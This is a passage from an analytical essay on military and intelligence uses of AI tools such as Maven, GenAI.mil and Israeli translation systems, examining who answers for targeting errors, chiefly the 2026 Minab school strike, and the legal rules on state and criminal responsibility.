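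Vincent (2026) first reported the October change in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. According to The Vanguard USA's summary of that report, *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, the Marines sent a message telling each command to name someone to lead Maven's introduction. This does not make that person answerable for the software's mistakes.

### What a user sees and does

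Most public descriptions of Maven's screen come from Palantir's own demonstrations. They show a platform that draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. The screen marks detections with yellow boxes, and friendly forces and no-strike zones with blue outlines.

An analyst watching the river in the earlier example might see a yellow box appear among the trees. They would open the image and decide whether the object was a tank. If it was, and the staff wanted to attack it, a tool called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender would propose an aircraft or other weapon and the munition to use. A commander could then compare the options, and the staff could follow the result on the same screen.

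This saves people from copying coordinates between systems, a common source of errors. But a blue outline appears around a school only if somebody has entered it in the database.

According to Terrill, officials say the military also uses Maven to process about 6 million pages of text a day. Reading all of it would take 20,000 people at 300 pages a day each, so staff can check the results only by sampling them or looking up the passages that matter to a decision.

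NGA's then director, Frank Whitworth, said Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly used about 20 people to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people had to review 1,000 recommendations an hour, they could spend only 72 seconds on each.

The actual pace in Iran was much slower. Stanley said Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, which is about 14 an hour. A single 20-person team working around the clock would have had about 84 minutes of staff time per target, or 29 minutes on the first day, when the military reportedly processed 1,000 targets. These averages would allow a serious review, but they do not show that one took place. They also omit targets that staff considered and rejected, and do not show how fast the work went in the busiest hours.

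### Marines reading the foreign press

The 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit, a force of about 2,500 that operates from Navy ships, tried generative AI in the Pacific in 2024. The tool came from Vannevar Labs, an American company that sells intelligence software. O'Donnell (2025) interviewed two of the unit's officers for *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Captain Kristin Enzenauer used language models to translate and summarise foreign news, and Captain Will Lowdon used AI to help write daily and weekly intelligence reports for commanders.

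Enzenauer described her task in more detail to the news site DefenseScoop, which Vannevar Labs quotes on its website. The tool found every mention of the unit in foreign media and summarised how the coverage portrayed it. She presented the results to commanders "probably biweekly". The unit's commander at the time, Colonel Sean Dynan, called this use "the tip of the iceberg". The officers had used the tool themselves, so they are better witnesses than a salesperson, but the company naturally chose favourable remarks to reprint.

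Lowdon told O'Donnell that the Marines still had to validate the sources. He also said commanders encouraged the use of language models because the models saved effort when events moved quickly. Validating sources is unlikely to reveal a critical article that the tool left out, or show whether the tool classified the tone of the coverage correctly.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told O'Donnell she was worried about the tone judgements because sentiment is highly subjective and even people would struggle to judge it from media alone. If software wrongly detects hostility or misses it, commanders may misjudge a situation or escalate it unnecessarily. For example, a friendly newspaper may quote a Chinese spokesman who calls the Marines' visit a provocation, and software may score the whole article as hostile. A commander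 who saw only a fall in the average score would miss the error, which an officer who opened the article would notice.

A deployed unit in the trial found the tool useful enough to keep using. But nobody has published a comparison between these reports and ones that officers wrote without AI, so the trial does not show whether commanders ended up better informed.

### GenAI.mil

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its roughly 3 million military and civilian personnel access to commercial language models. Google's Gemini came first, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, and the Pentagon added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT in August 2026.

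Published user numbers for GenAI.mil conflict. The Pentagon counted over a million users by February 2026, and Stanley put the number at 1.7 million in the summer, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported that on 22 September Mazol repeated 1.7 million as the number who had ever used the site and said about half a million used generative AI "pretty much every day". Two days later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported that the Pentagon's top AI officer had claimed over 2 million users in a single week. A site cannot have more users in one week than it has ever had, so at least one figure must be out of date, wrong or based on a different way of counting.

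Some press reports conflict with Mazol's figures. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) described the 1.5 million as daily users, three times the number of regular users that Mazol gave three months later. The article also says the site had 80,000 users at its launch. Mazol used that figure for everyone in the department who was using generative AI in January 2025, when the Trump administration took office. Those people were using older tools that the military had built itself.

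Average use was light in the first months. The Pentagon said in May 2026 that more than 1.3 million people had written tens of millions of prompts in five months, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). That is an average of about 15 to 75 prompts each, or at most one every other day.

Much of this use is office work. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some personnel have praised the site for writing memos, preparing slides and drafting award nominations, while others have questioned its military value and worried about invented answers and leaks. One defence official dismissed it as "a collection of stovepiped commercial products". In September, Mazol still described extending the site to secret and top-secret networks as a plan, so the user numbers are weak evidence of how analysts handle classified intelligence.

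Hale (2026) reports in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* that Pentagon officials have boasted of using the site to generate reports to Congress. Congress is one of the bodies that can demand explanations from the armed forces, so this office use bears directly on accountability. If a model drafts the explanation and the responsible official only skims it, legislators may learn little about what that official knew or why the department acted. A careful official could use the same tool to produce a clearer report sooner.

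### The CIA's machine-written report

News outlets have described the CIA's first AI-generated intelligence report differently. All were reporting a speech that the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, gave on 9 April 2026. Defense One, whose reporter attended, wrote that the agency had used AI to generate a report. A Politico article reposted by Simple News Channel (2026) called it the agency's first "autonomous" report, and Semafor wrote that no human was involved. The event's host, SCSP, a nonprofit that promotes the use of AI in national security, called it "AI-assisted" in *AI+Intelligence Summit*.

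An analyst may have chosen the evidence and approved every judgement in an AI-assisted report, whereas people may only have requested and released an autonomous one. The number of outlets using the word "autonomous" doesn't show which description is right, since some were repeating each other. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, for example, credits Politico for its phrase "fully autonomous". None of these accounts identifies the report's subject or readers, or explains whether anyone checked it.

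Ellis's figure of 300 AI projects is similarly hard to interpret. According to Politico, the agency tested the projects in 2025, and they included translation and processing large datasets. Some of the tests may have failed, so the figure does not show how many tools are in daily use.

Ellis expected the AI "co-workers" to be part of all the agency's analytic platforms within a couple of years, and officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. He said the agency would ensure "human beings are the ones making key decisions", but the published accounts do not explain which decisions count as key. In the earlier example, the general's decision to bomb the bridging equipment would surely count, but an agent's choice of which 20 of 5,000 messages to show an analyst might not, although it could determine what the general decides.

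CIA director John Ratcliffe said in a speech in June that the agency would take "smart risks, experiment, and course correct", and that only people could decide which path to follow (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). He also said it had completed nearly 400 technology acquisitions in six months, whereas buying and approving a single system had often taken three years. He described successful operations in Venezuela and Iran, and called the intelligence for one of them "flawless". Correcting course depends on someone noticing errors, but he gave no example of an AI error and no error rate.

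The American military used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir, in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fudan University. The operation took place shortly before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became public. The model's role is not publicly known and could have been anything from summarising documents to helping plan the raid.

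### Intercepted Arabic in Israel

The most detailed public evidence of translation errors comes from Israel. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) is an Associated Press investigation of the Israeli military's use of commercial AI. It draws on internal company data and documents, and on interviews with six current and former members of the army and 14 current and former technology workers, most of whom spoke anonymously. According to the data, by March 2024 the military was using Microsoft and OpenAI tools nearly 200 times as much as in the week before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

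According to an Israeli intelligence officer, the military used Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe, translate and search intercepted calls and messages. Analysts could then compare the results with the army's own targeting systems. The military says an Arabic-speaking officer must review every translated phone call used to identify a target.

One officer told the Associated Press how that check had failed. In Arabic, the word for the grip on a rocket launcher's tube is also the word for "payment". The software used the wrong meaning, and the person verifying the translation did not notice at first. People who had only talked about payments could have ended up on target lists. The officer said he happened to be there and caught the mistake.

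The same officer described a second error, in the data attached to people's profiles. A spreadsheet titled "finals" listed at least 1,000 students due to take an exam in part of Gaza, and the system had treated them as potential militants. For several of them, he said, the list was the only incriminating evidence on file. The title was accurate but the software misinterpreted the list, so perfect translation would not have prevented the error.

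Both accounts come from one anonymous officer, who corrected both errors before they could lead to a strike. They show that such errors occur and that a required human check can miss one, but not how often. One error was caught by luck, which suggests that others were missed, though a supporter of the system could reply that colleagues would have caught it later. The military says its tools make intelligence more accurate and have often helped to minimise civilian casualties, but it declined to answer detailed questions about its use of commercial AI.

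Officers also need time to use the checks. Listening to the original call is an extra step, and one officer worried that young colleagues under pressure to find targets would jump to conclusions. Tal Mimran, a former legal officer in the Israeli reserves, said a team of up to 20 people once needed a day or more to approve one strike, while the military now approves hundreds a week. He thought some people might also be afraid of contradicting the machine and being wrong.

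Unit 8200, Israel's main signals-intelligence unit, has tried to build a language model better suited to spoken Arabic. In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reported that the unit was training the model on millions of intercepted conversations. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that it existed, according to Arab News' *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like AI tool targeting Palestinians, says investigation*. The unit wanted a chatbot that could answer questions about the people it monitors, and trained it on Palestinian and Lebanese dialects, according to The Jerusalem Post. OpenAI had refused to give the unit direct access to its own model, Madhyamam reports.

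Training on real calls should reduce dialect errors, but it would do little to prevent a mistake like the one with the exam list. A chatbot's fluent answer about a named person could make such a mistake harder to notice. The model was still in training when the journalists described it, and no test results are public.

A separate investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources. It found that the unit had used Azure since 2022 to store recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls a day, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. This is surveillance of a whole population, though the recordings could also help an investigator check a disputed transcript.

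Microsoft acknowledged in May 2025 that it had supplied AI to the Israeli military for the war, but denied that anyone had used it to harm people in Gaza (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025, *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*). That September, after a further review supported parts of the reporting on the call archive, the company cut off some of its services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Journalists' reporting from leaked documents thus had consequences for Microsoft's relationship with a customer, but not for any person who had made a wrong decision.

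### Ukraine, NATO and China

Russian troops often used unencrypted radios early in their 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and volunteers put intercepted conversations online. The American company Primer told Wired magazine that spring that it had adapted its software to transcribe and translate this traffic and pick out important passages. This vendor's account shows that such processing was possible within weeks of the invasion, but not how accurate it was or what Ukrainian commanders did with the results. Ukrainian forces have good reason to keep those details secret, because Russian units could change how they talk if they learned which transmissions the software can process.

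NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs the alliance's military operations. NATO said the purchase took only six months and that the system would help with targeting, planning and combining intelligence. The announcement contains no performance results. It is also harder to determine who answers for an error in an alliance. One member's analysts might use another's satellite image to confirm a target for a third member to strike, and each government could ask only its own officers to explain themselves.

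Evidence about China comes mostly from research papers and procurement records. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, some from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into a tool called ChatBIT for answering military questions. The researchers did not say whether the army had put it into service. In 2025 the American security company Recorded Future concluded that the Chinese military and its suppliers were probably applying language models to intelligence work, including models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Papers and purchases show what an army wants and can obtain, but they are weak evidence of what its analysts use every day. Even *Drawing the Line*, a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, examines American practice.

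### Totals without error rates

Stanley gave a total of 13,000 targets but did not say how many were mistakes. An error rate of one in a thousand would mean the campaign struck 13 wrong targets, and a rate of one in a hundred would mean 130.

Armed forces have a good reason to keep some error rates secret. If an enemy learned that Maven misses most launchers under a certain net, it could buy that net. But this does not justify withholding everything. The Pentagon could publish the overall share of alerts that analysts reject, or the share of planted errors they catch, without identifying the objects or places involved. It already publishes the number of targets it strikes, which may reveal more about its operations.

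Secrecy is one obstacle to tracing military use of language models. Another is that, as Fudan University points out, the models can enter a military system through plug-ins and connections to other software, without anyone buying them as weapons. Contracts may also forbid companies to explain how the armed forces use their models. As a result, investigators may not know which company to question, or even that a model was involved.

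A failed strike can stay hidden among reported successes for a long time. In November 2023, an Israeli aircraft hit a car in southern Lebanon carrying Hoda Hijazi, her mother and her three daughters, aged 10, 12 and 14, as they fled the fighting. Only Hijazi survived. The next day the military released video of the strike along with similar clips and said its jets had hit just over 450 Hamas targets. The Associated Press later matched the road in the video to the place where the girls died, and a source with knowledge of the strike confirmed that it was a mistake.

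An Israeli intelligence officer told the agency that AI had helped pinpoint every target in the previous three years. He thought that in this case it had probably identified a house, other intelligence had placed a person there, and people had then decided to attack the car. The error could have occurred at any of these steps. A military spokesperson denied that AI was used during the strike itself but would not say whether it had helped select the target. The military said officials had examined the incident and expressed "sorrow for the outcome".

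## The Minab school strike as a case study

The American strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed more than 150 people on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran. Unlike the strike on the Hijazi family, it was too large to stay hidden. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that their own forces were responsible. But the Pentagon has not published its findings. Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to steer blame away from their own offices.

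### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show both in one compound, while images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, adds that the watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and the walls were painted blue and pink. By 2018, satellite images showed a football pitch and play markings. The school had also had an online presence for years, so public information was enough to identify the building as a school.

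In 2019 an American intelligence analyst studying possible targets in Iran noticed the changes and wrote a comment in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official targeting database, and the comment never reached commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), another Bloomberg report. Others reviewed the building several times in later years, and none of them updated the database either.

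The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often has to be updated by hand. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, called it "unable to meet current needs". Its replacement is years behind schedule, and Pentagon doctrine revised in April 2026 still treats MIDB as the authoritative source for targets. MIDB is also the national database for no-strike lists, which name protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Officers who compared the target list with the no-strike list would probably have found no conflict, because both relied on the same outdated record.

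The armed forces knew that such records take a long time to correct. In the mid-2010s, some of their data on Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, they needed more than a year to update their data on the most important targets there.

### The last days before the war

Before the attack on Iran, analysts updated mobile and more threatening targets first and did not finish the rest. This order makes sense if the main worry is that a target has moved, but the occupants of a fixed building can also change.

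The software staff used to develop targets contained alerts prompting them to re-verify old information. In July, CNN's sources said senior commanders had bypassed these alerts to provide targets quickly, as Aydogan (2026) recounts in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. Two sources gave "expediency" as the reason. A flagged site could go on the strike list only with a senior officer's approval, according to a Bulgarian account of the CNN story.

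Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, so the alerts may have covered a large part of the list rather than singling out the school. Even so, the alerts showed commanders that they were accepting an unknown number of errors.

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, and US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the operation, considered the Guard's navy a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and the site was among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken staff hours in past conflicts, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, compared with 300 to 500 a day three weeks later, according to CSIS figures cited by Al-Monitor (2026).

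The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which help planners confirm that targets are military and help draw up no-strike lists (Michigan Public, 2026), might have checked the school separately. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90%, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from the teams reviewed the Minab site. Officials cited by Bloomberg blamed the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. The review had become routine but was not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether it would have caught the mistake. Even with its original ten people, Centcom's team would have had about 100 targets per person for the first day.

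Commanders can also order "target vetting", an optional check of the intelligence behind each target, including any new imagery. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip this check for the opening day of a campaign. Centcom did vet targets before the attack, so either this target was not vetted or the vetting missed the error.

### The strike and the dead

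Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that Saturday morning, a school day in Iran. Teachers in Minab phoned parents and asked them to fetch their children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. One father collected his son, drove to a supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

The missiles were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which only the United States is known to have used in this war. Bloomberg counts two on the school and its grounds. Just Security counts three, and reports that the principal moved pupils into a prayer room after the first hit and that the second missile struck that room. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* includes a report of two strikes about 40 minutes apart. If the gap was that long, someone might have had time to call off the second strike. The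 Pentagon's investigators should have the launch times, and whether there was time to call off the strike does not depend on how the school got onto the target list.

The death tolls differ because Iran kept most foreign reporters out and published no full list of names. Human Rights Watch (2026) checked lists with dozens of names and matched some with details on body bags and caskets. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted at least 178 dead in total from the Minab strike and a second strike in the city of Lamerd. Subtracting the 22 dead it reports for Lamerd leaves 156 for Minab.

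| Who counted | Dead in Minab | Children among them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airwars, a research group in London | 157–168 | at least 123 | Associated Press |
| Local prosecutors | 156 | 120 | Bulgarian account |
| UN mission, by subtraction | at least 156 | – | Gulf News |
| Iranian state media | 168 | most | Gulf News |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | Aydogan |
| Iranian authorities | at least 175 | – | Human Rights Watch |

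The figure of 168 appears both as the total and as the number of children, so someone may have confused the two. Airwars is the most reliable of these sources because it identified 157 victims, including 26 school staff and five parents. In March, Fox News quoted an Iranian-American journalist who doubted the official figures and said nobody outside the regime had confirmed them. That doubt was reasonable then, but Airwars has since confirmed most of the deaths.

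### Would it have happened without the software?

According to Artificial Bureaucracy's essay *Kill Chain*, early coverage centred on whether Anthropic's model Claude had chosen the school. Maven used Claude to scan and summarise documents. In March, Semafor published *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). In it, former military officials and others familiar with the campaign said analysts had missed small changes in the images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. By this account, AI would probably not have made the mistake, since even an internet search could have turned up the school.

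Without Maven, officers working by hand would have read the same wrong record, and a Guard naval base would have been an obvious target on the first day of a war with Iran. Albergotti's sources are therefore probably right that the software did not create the error. But preparing a list of 1,000 targets by hand would have taken many more people or much more time. More people would have had more chances to recognise a playground, although several reviewers had already missed it in earlier years.

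The claim that AI would have avoided the mistake is about software that, as far as is known, nobody used on this building. According to Albergotti, reviewers would normally have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images only after noticing something odd.

Officials who took part in the Pentagon's investigation gave Bloomberg a different account in September. They described an accumulation of small failures. One was that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why the staff expected this. Without Maven, some officers might have checked the intelligence themselves. The staff's reliance on Maven resembles the omission errors of automation bias, but they seem to have misunderstood what the software was for, which better training could have corrected.

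This is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that alerts existed and commanders bypassed them. The alerts may have been in a different program from the one the staff relied on, or the staff may have known that the records were old but assumed Maven would catch any error that mattered.

The time Maven saved is also weaker evidence against the system than it seems. The record had been wrong for about a decade, so a few more hours of routine preparation would probably not have corrected it. Commanders could have used the saved hours to check their oldest records, but they were under orders to strike many targets quickly.

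Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault and that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Its defence about the data is sound, because the bad record existed independently of Palantir. Its claim about identifying deficiencies concerns the company's duties, so imagining the strike without Maven does not test it. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the information, and that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contracts specify.

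After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. According to a person familiar with the work, the feature has already caught some anomalies. A similar check in February might have flagged the school. That does not prove that Palantir was obliged to provide one, but it raises the question of why neither the company nor the Pentagon had thought to include it. Commanders who bypassed one set of alerts also might not have acted on another.

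Just Security suggests that software could also have contributed without making an error. Maven may have "laundered" the old label by presenting it among fresh recommendations, so that officers thought somebody had recently analysed it. This is plausible, but no published evidence shows what the officers thought.

The account that officials gave Bloomberg fits the available facts best. Those officials had direct knowledge of the investigation and did not claim that Maven was the main cause, whereas Albergotti's sources spoke less than three weeks after the strike. To show that reliance on Maven made a difference, the Pentagon would have to compare how carefully staff checked targets with and without it.

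### Who could be made to answer

The table applies the four conditions of answerability to everyone with a substantial part in the strike, assuming that the press accounts are correct.

| | Whose decision? | Could they have known? | Could they have acted otherwise? | Who can question them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst in 2019 | Only the comment | Yes, and did | Perhaps, by pressing the point | Their own agency |
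| Database owner | An agency's, over many years | Yes | Yes, but slowly | Pentagon, Congress |
| Targeting staff | Their part of the target file | Yes, from recent images | Partly, with little time | Superiors, military courts |
| Commander | Yes, approval of the strike | Knew the data were old | Yes | Superiors, military courts, Congress |
| Palantir | Design of the software | Unclear | Yes, by offering a check | Pentagon, Congress |
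| Political leaders | Pace of the attack, staff cuts | The general risk | Yes | Congress, voters |

The analyst has the least to answer for. According to The New York Times, the analyst also told one other person. An inquiry might ask whether the analyst knew that the comment would not be passed on, but it has better reason to question the later reviewers who left the entry unchanged.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs MIDB and supplied the outdated data. It had known about the database's weaknesses since at least the 2020 audit. But the failure spans a decade in which officials and budgets presumably changed, so it is a clear example of the problem of many hands. A current director could explain the delays to Congress but might fairly object to being punished for all of them.

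Centcom's targeting officers created the coordinates from the DIA's data. Under American doctrine they should have reviewed other sources instead of just accepting the label. They could have found the school in a recent satellite image, but they were working through a very long list at a pace set by others. If they were punished and those who set the pace and bypassed the alerts were not, they would have good reason to call themselves scapegoats. Military lawyers also review targets, but a legal review based on the same label would not have revealed the problem.

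The senior commanders who approved the targets come closest to meeting all four conditions. Doctrine makes commanders responsible for the decision to strike, and CNN's sources say these commanders had been warned that the information was old. They could argue that they would have lost the element of surprise by waiting, and that the base next door was a real military site. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, told Congress in May that the investigation was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. But commanders could have attacked the base without hitting buildings that nobody had checked.

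Palantir's responsibility depends largely on what its employees knew. Some of them, including former senior officers, work inside Centcom's headquarters in Florida to keep the software running. If they knew that staff there expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence, they should have corrected the misunderstanding. No published account shows that they knew.

Hegseth and the White House could have foreseen that a much faster campaign with far fewer civilian-harm staff would produce more mistakes, even though they could not have known about this one building. They are answerable for accepting that risk. This accountability is political, and Congress can pursue it without first finding out who entered the coordinates.

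Fewer people could be held criminally liable. According to Just Security, a war-crimes prosecution is unlikely because it would generally require intent, and a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law is more realistic. Prosecutors would have to show that a particular person neglected a duty that he or she knew or should have known about. The charge applies only to uniformed personnel, so prosecutors could not bring it against Palantir's employees, civilian staff at the DIA or Hegseth.

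### What the inquiries have produced

By 11 March, The New York Times (2026) was reporting that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Hegseth then announced a formal inquiry under a general from outside Centcom. In April, the general submitted a report to Centcom, whose own officers had prepared and approved the strike. Centcom has held the report since, although Cooper, who ordered the investigation, has promised transparency.

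Staff had interviewed people involved in the strike, and their answers might have helped commanders who were still bombing Iran avoid similar mistakes. But Centcom restricted the material to a handful of officers, according to Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The Pentagon had also not asked the DIA for the full intelligence review that usually follows a major strike. An official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review, while one of Cohen's sources said both could have gone ahead together.

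Another of Cohen's explanations is that Pentagon leaders feared a repeat of 2025, when a DIA review of the kind now missing contradicted President Trump's claim that American bombing had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The review angered Hegseth and the White House, and the agency's director later lost his job. If Cohen's sources are right, officials had already seen that someone could be fired over an unwelcome assessment.

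Trump has changed his account several times. He first blamed Iran, then said he was unsure, and then said he would accept the inquiry's result, according to an early report carried by the television station KTNV. In June he said "I don't think it was us". In July he acknowledged that old intelligence or an American mistake might have caused the strike, but doubted anyone could ever be sure. He also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated.

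Members of Congress have asked repeatedly for the report. In July more than two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified version within a week and a plan to prevent another such strike, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). They received no findings, and more than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote again in October. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the armed services and intelligence committees, has also said Congress has not been told enough.

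That month, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would stay unpublished until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It had still not been published by early December. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also sought to force its release. The House deadline may not help much, because the Pentagon says the investigation is still going on, although officials told Bloomberg that it has been all but complete for months.

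The UN mission gave the only official public judgement when it found, on 17 September, reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, specifically an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission held that the United States knew of a "substantial risk" of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The mission had no access to the Pentagon's files.

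Just Security published its more cautious view before CNN reported the bypassed alerts, which make recklessness easier to argue. But a commander warned that a record is old may still not know that the building is a school. Whether commanders were reckless depends partly on how they understood the alerts, and the unpublished report may include their explanations.

The mission also says the Americans had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The other accounts describe an old naval facility that nobody had examined properly. If the mission is right, somebody had received new information about the site shortly before the strike, and the failure to re-examine the site would be much harder to excuse.

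The State Department said it gives the findings no credibility, and the White House said only Iran had committed war crimes. The mission has no power to punish anyone, though its findings could support later cases in international courts. In Bovens's terms, the mission is a forum that can judge, but the United States has refused to explain its actions to the mission.

The victims' families are even less able to ask questions. Iran used the children's deaths in its propaganda, and a Minab resident told the Associated Press that the authorities made all the bereaved parents attend a state funeral. Families feared punishment for speaking out, and the authorities reportedly detained people who tried to contact foreign media.

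### Kunduz, Kabul and Belgrade

Three earlier American mistakes show gaps in targeting that existed before Maven became central to it. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. The crew was looking for a different building that the Taliban had seized. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the aircraft had taken off in a hurry without the list. Just before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters that had the list, but nobody there noticed the match. As in Minab, the correct information existed but did not reach the people who needed it in time.

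President Obama apologised within days. In April 2016 the military released a redacted report of about 3,000 pages and announced that it had disciplined 16 people, including a general. The penalties included reprimands and removal from command, but nobody faced criminal charges. Médecins Sans Frontières asked for an independent international inquiry but did not get one.

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Operators had followed his car for about eight hours and mistaken him for a bomber. The Pentagon at first defended the strike, but admitted the mistake within a month, after journalists had shown who he was. An Air Force review attributed the mistake to confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for existing beliefs) and poor communication. It found no breach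 of the law, and the Pentagon disciplined no one. American forces were already using Maven during the evacuation, but the review did not attribute the mistake to software.

The Biden administration responded to Kabul by building up the civilian-harm teams that Hegseth later cut. This was an improvement, although it held no individual to account. After Minab, the Pentagon has so far neither made a quick admission, as it did after Kabul, nor issued a report and penalties, as it did after Kunduz. Officials reportedly knew the basic cause within days, so software does not explain this difference.

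The Minab case involves more people over a longer period than the Kunduz attack. The Kunduz investigators could follow one night's decisions through a crew, a ground commander and a headquarters. The Minab investigators have to examine an entry more than ten years old, a comment from 2019, several later reviews and a hurried war plan. An American official gave this as a reason for the delay.

An older case suggests that investigators can trace such an error. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA used an outdated map to locate a Yugoslav arms agency. The military's databases still showed the embassy at its old address. The following year, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

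## Laws, orders and contracts that say who must answer

In 2000, a committee advising prosecutors at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia recommended against a criminal investigation of the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It reasoned that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that senior leaders should not be charged because another agency had given them wrong information. The United States paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the dead and injured. One CIA officer lost their job over the error, but nobody went on trial. Under current international law, a fatal error by a decision-support system would probably have similar consequences.

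### States, attackers and commanders

Suppose software labels fourteen tractors as tanks, and everyone who sees the label believes it. The general by the river then orders a strike, which kills the families sheltering beside the tractors.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the same rule binds it as customary law, which comes from what states consistently do and accept as obligatory. Software changes little, because the state is still responsible when an officer acts on a software alert. However, the state owes compensation only if its forces broke the law of war.

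The rule they are most likely to have broken is the duty of precaution. People who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian, and must call the attack off if it turns out to be civilian. In case of doubt, they must treat people as civilians. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time. If a drone overhead could have shown the ploughs within two minutes, the forces that did not look broke the rule. If the enemy was already crossing under thick cloud, and the detector had performed well in tests on similar farmland, the forces may have done all that the law required. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake frees the state from liability altogether, which would leave the families with no legal claim against anyone.

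An outdated target file, as in Minab, is harder to excuse than a hurried decision because the state had years to correct the file. An analyst's silence, an agency's delay and a commander's haste also all count as conduct of the same state, so a claimant does not have to prove which contributed most. This makes state responsibility better suited to the problem of many hands than any rule that requires identifying one guilty person.

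Criminal liability depends on what a particular person knew and intended. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally, or to launch an attack knowing that civilian harm will be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. A general who mistook tractors for tanks did neither. The statute excuses a mistake of fact if it removes the required intent, even if the mistake was unreasonable.

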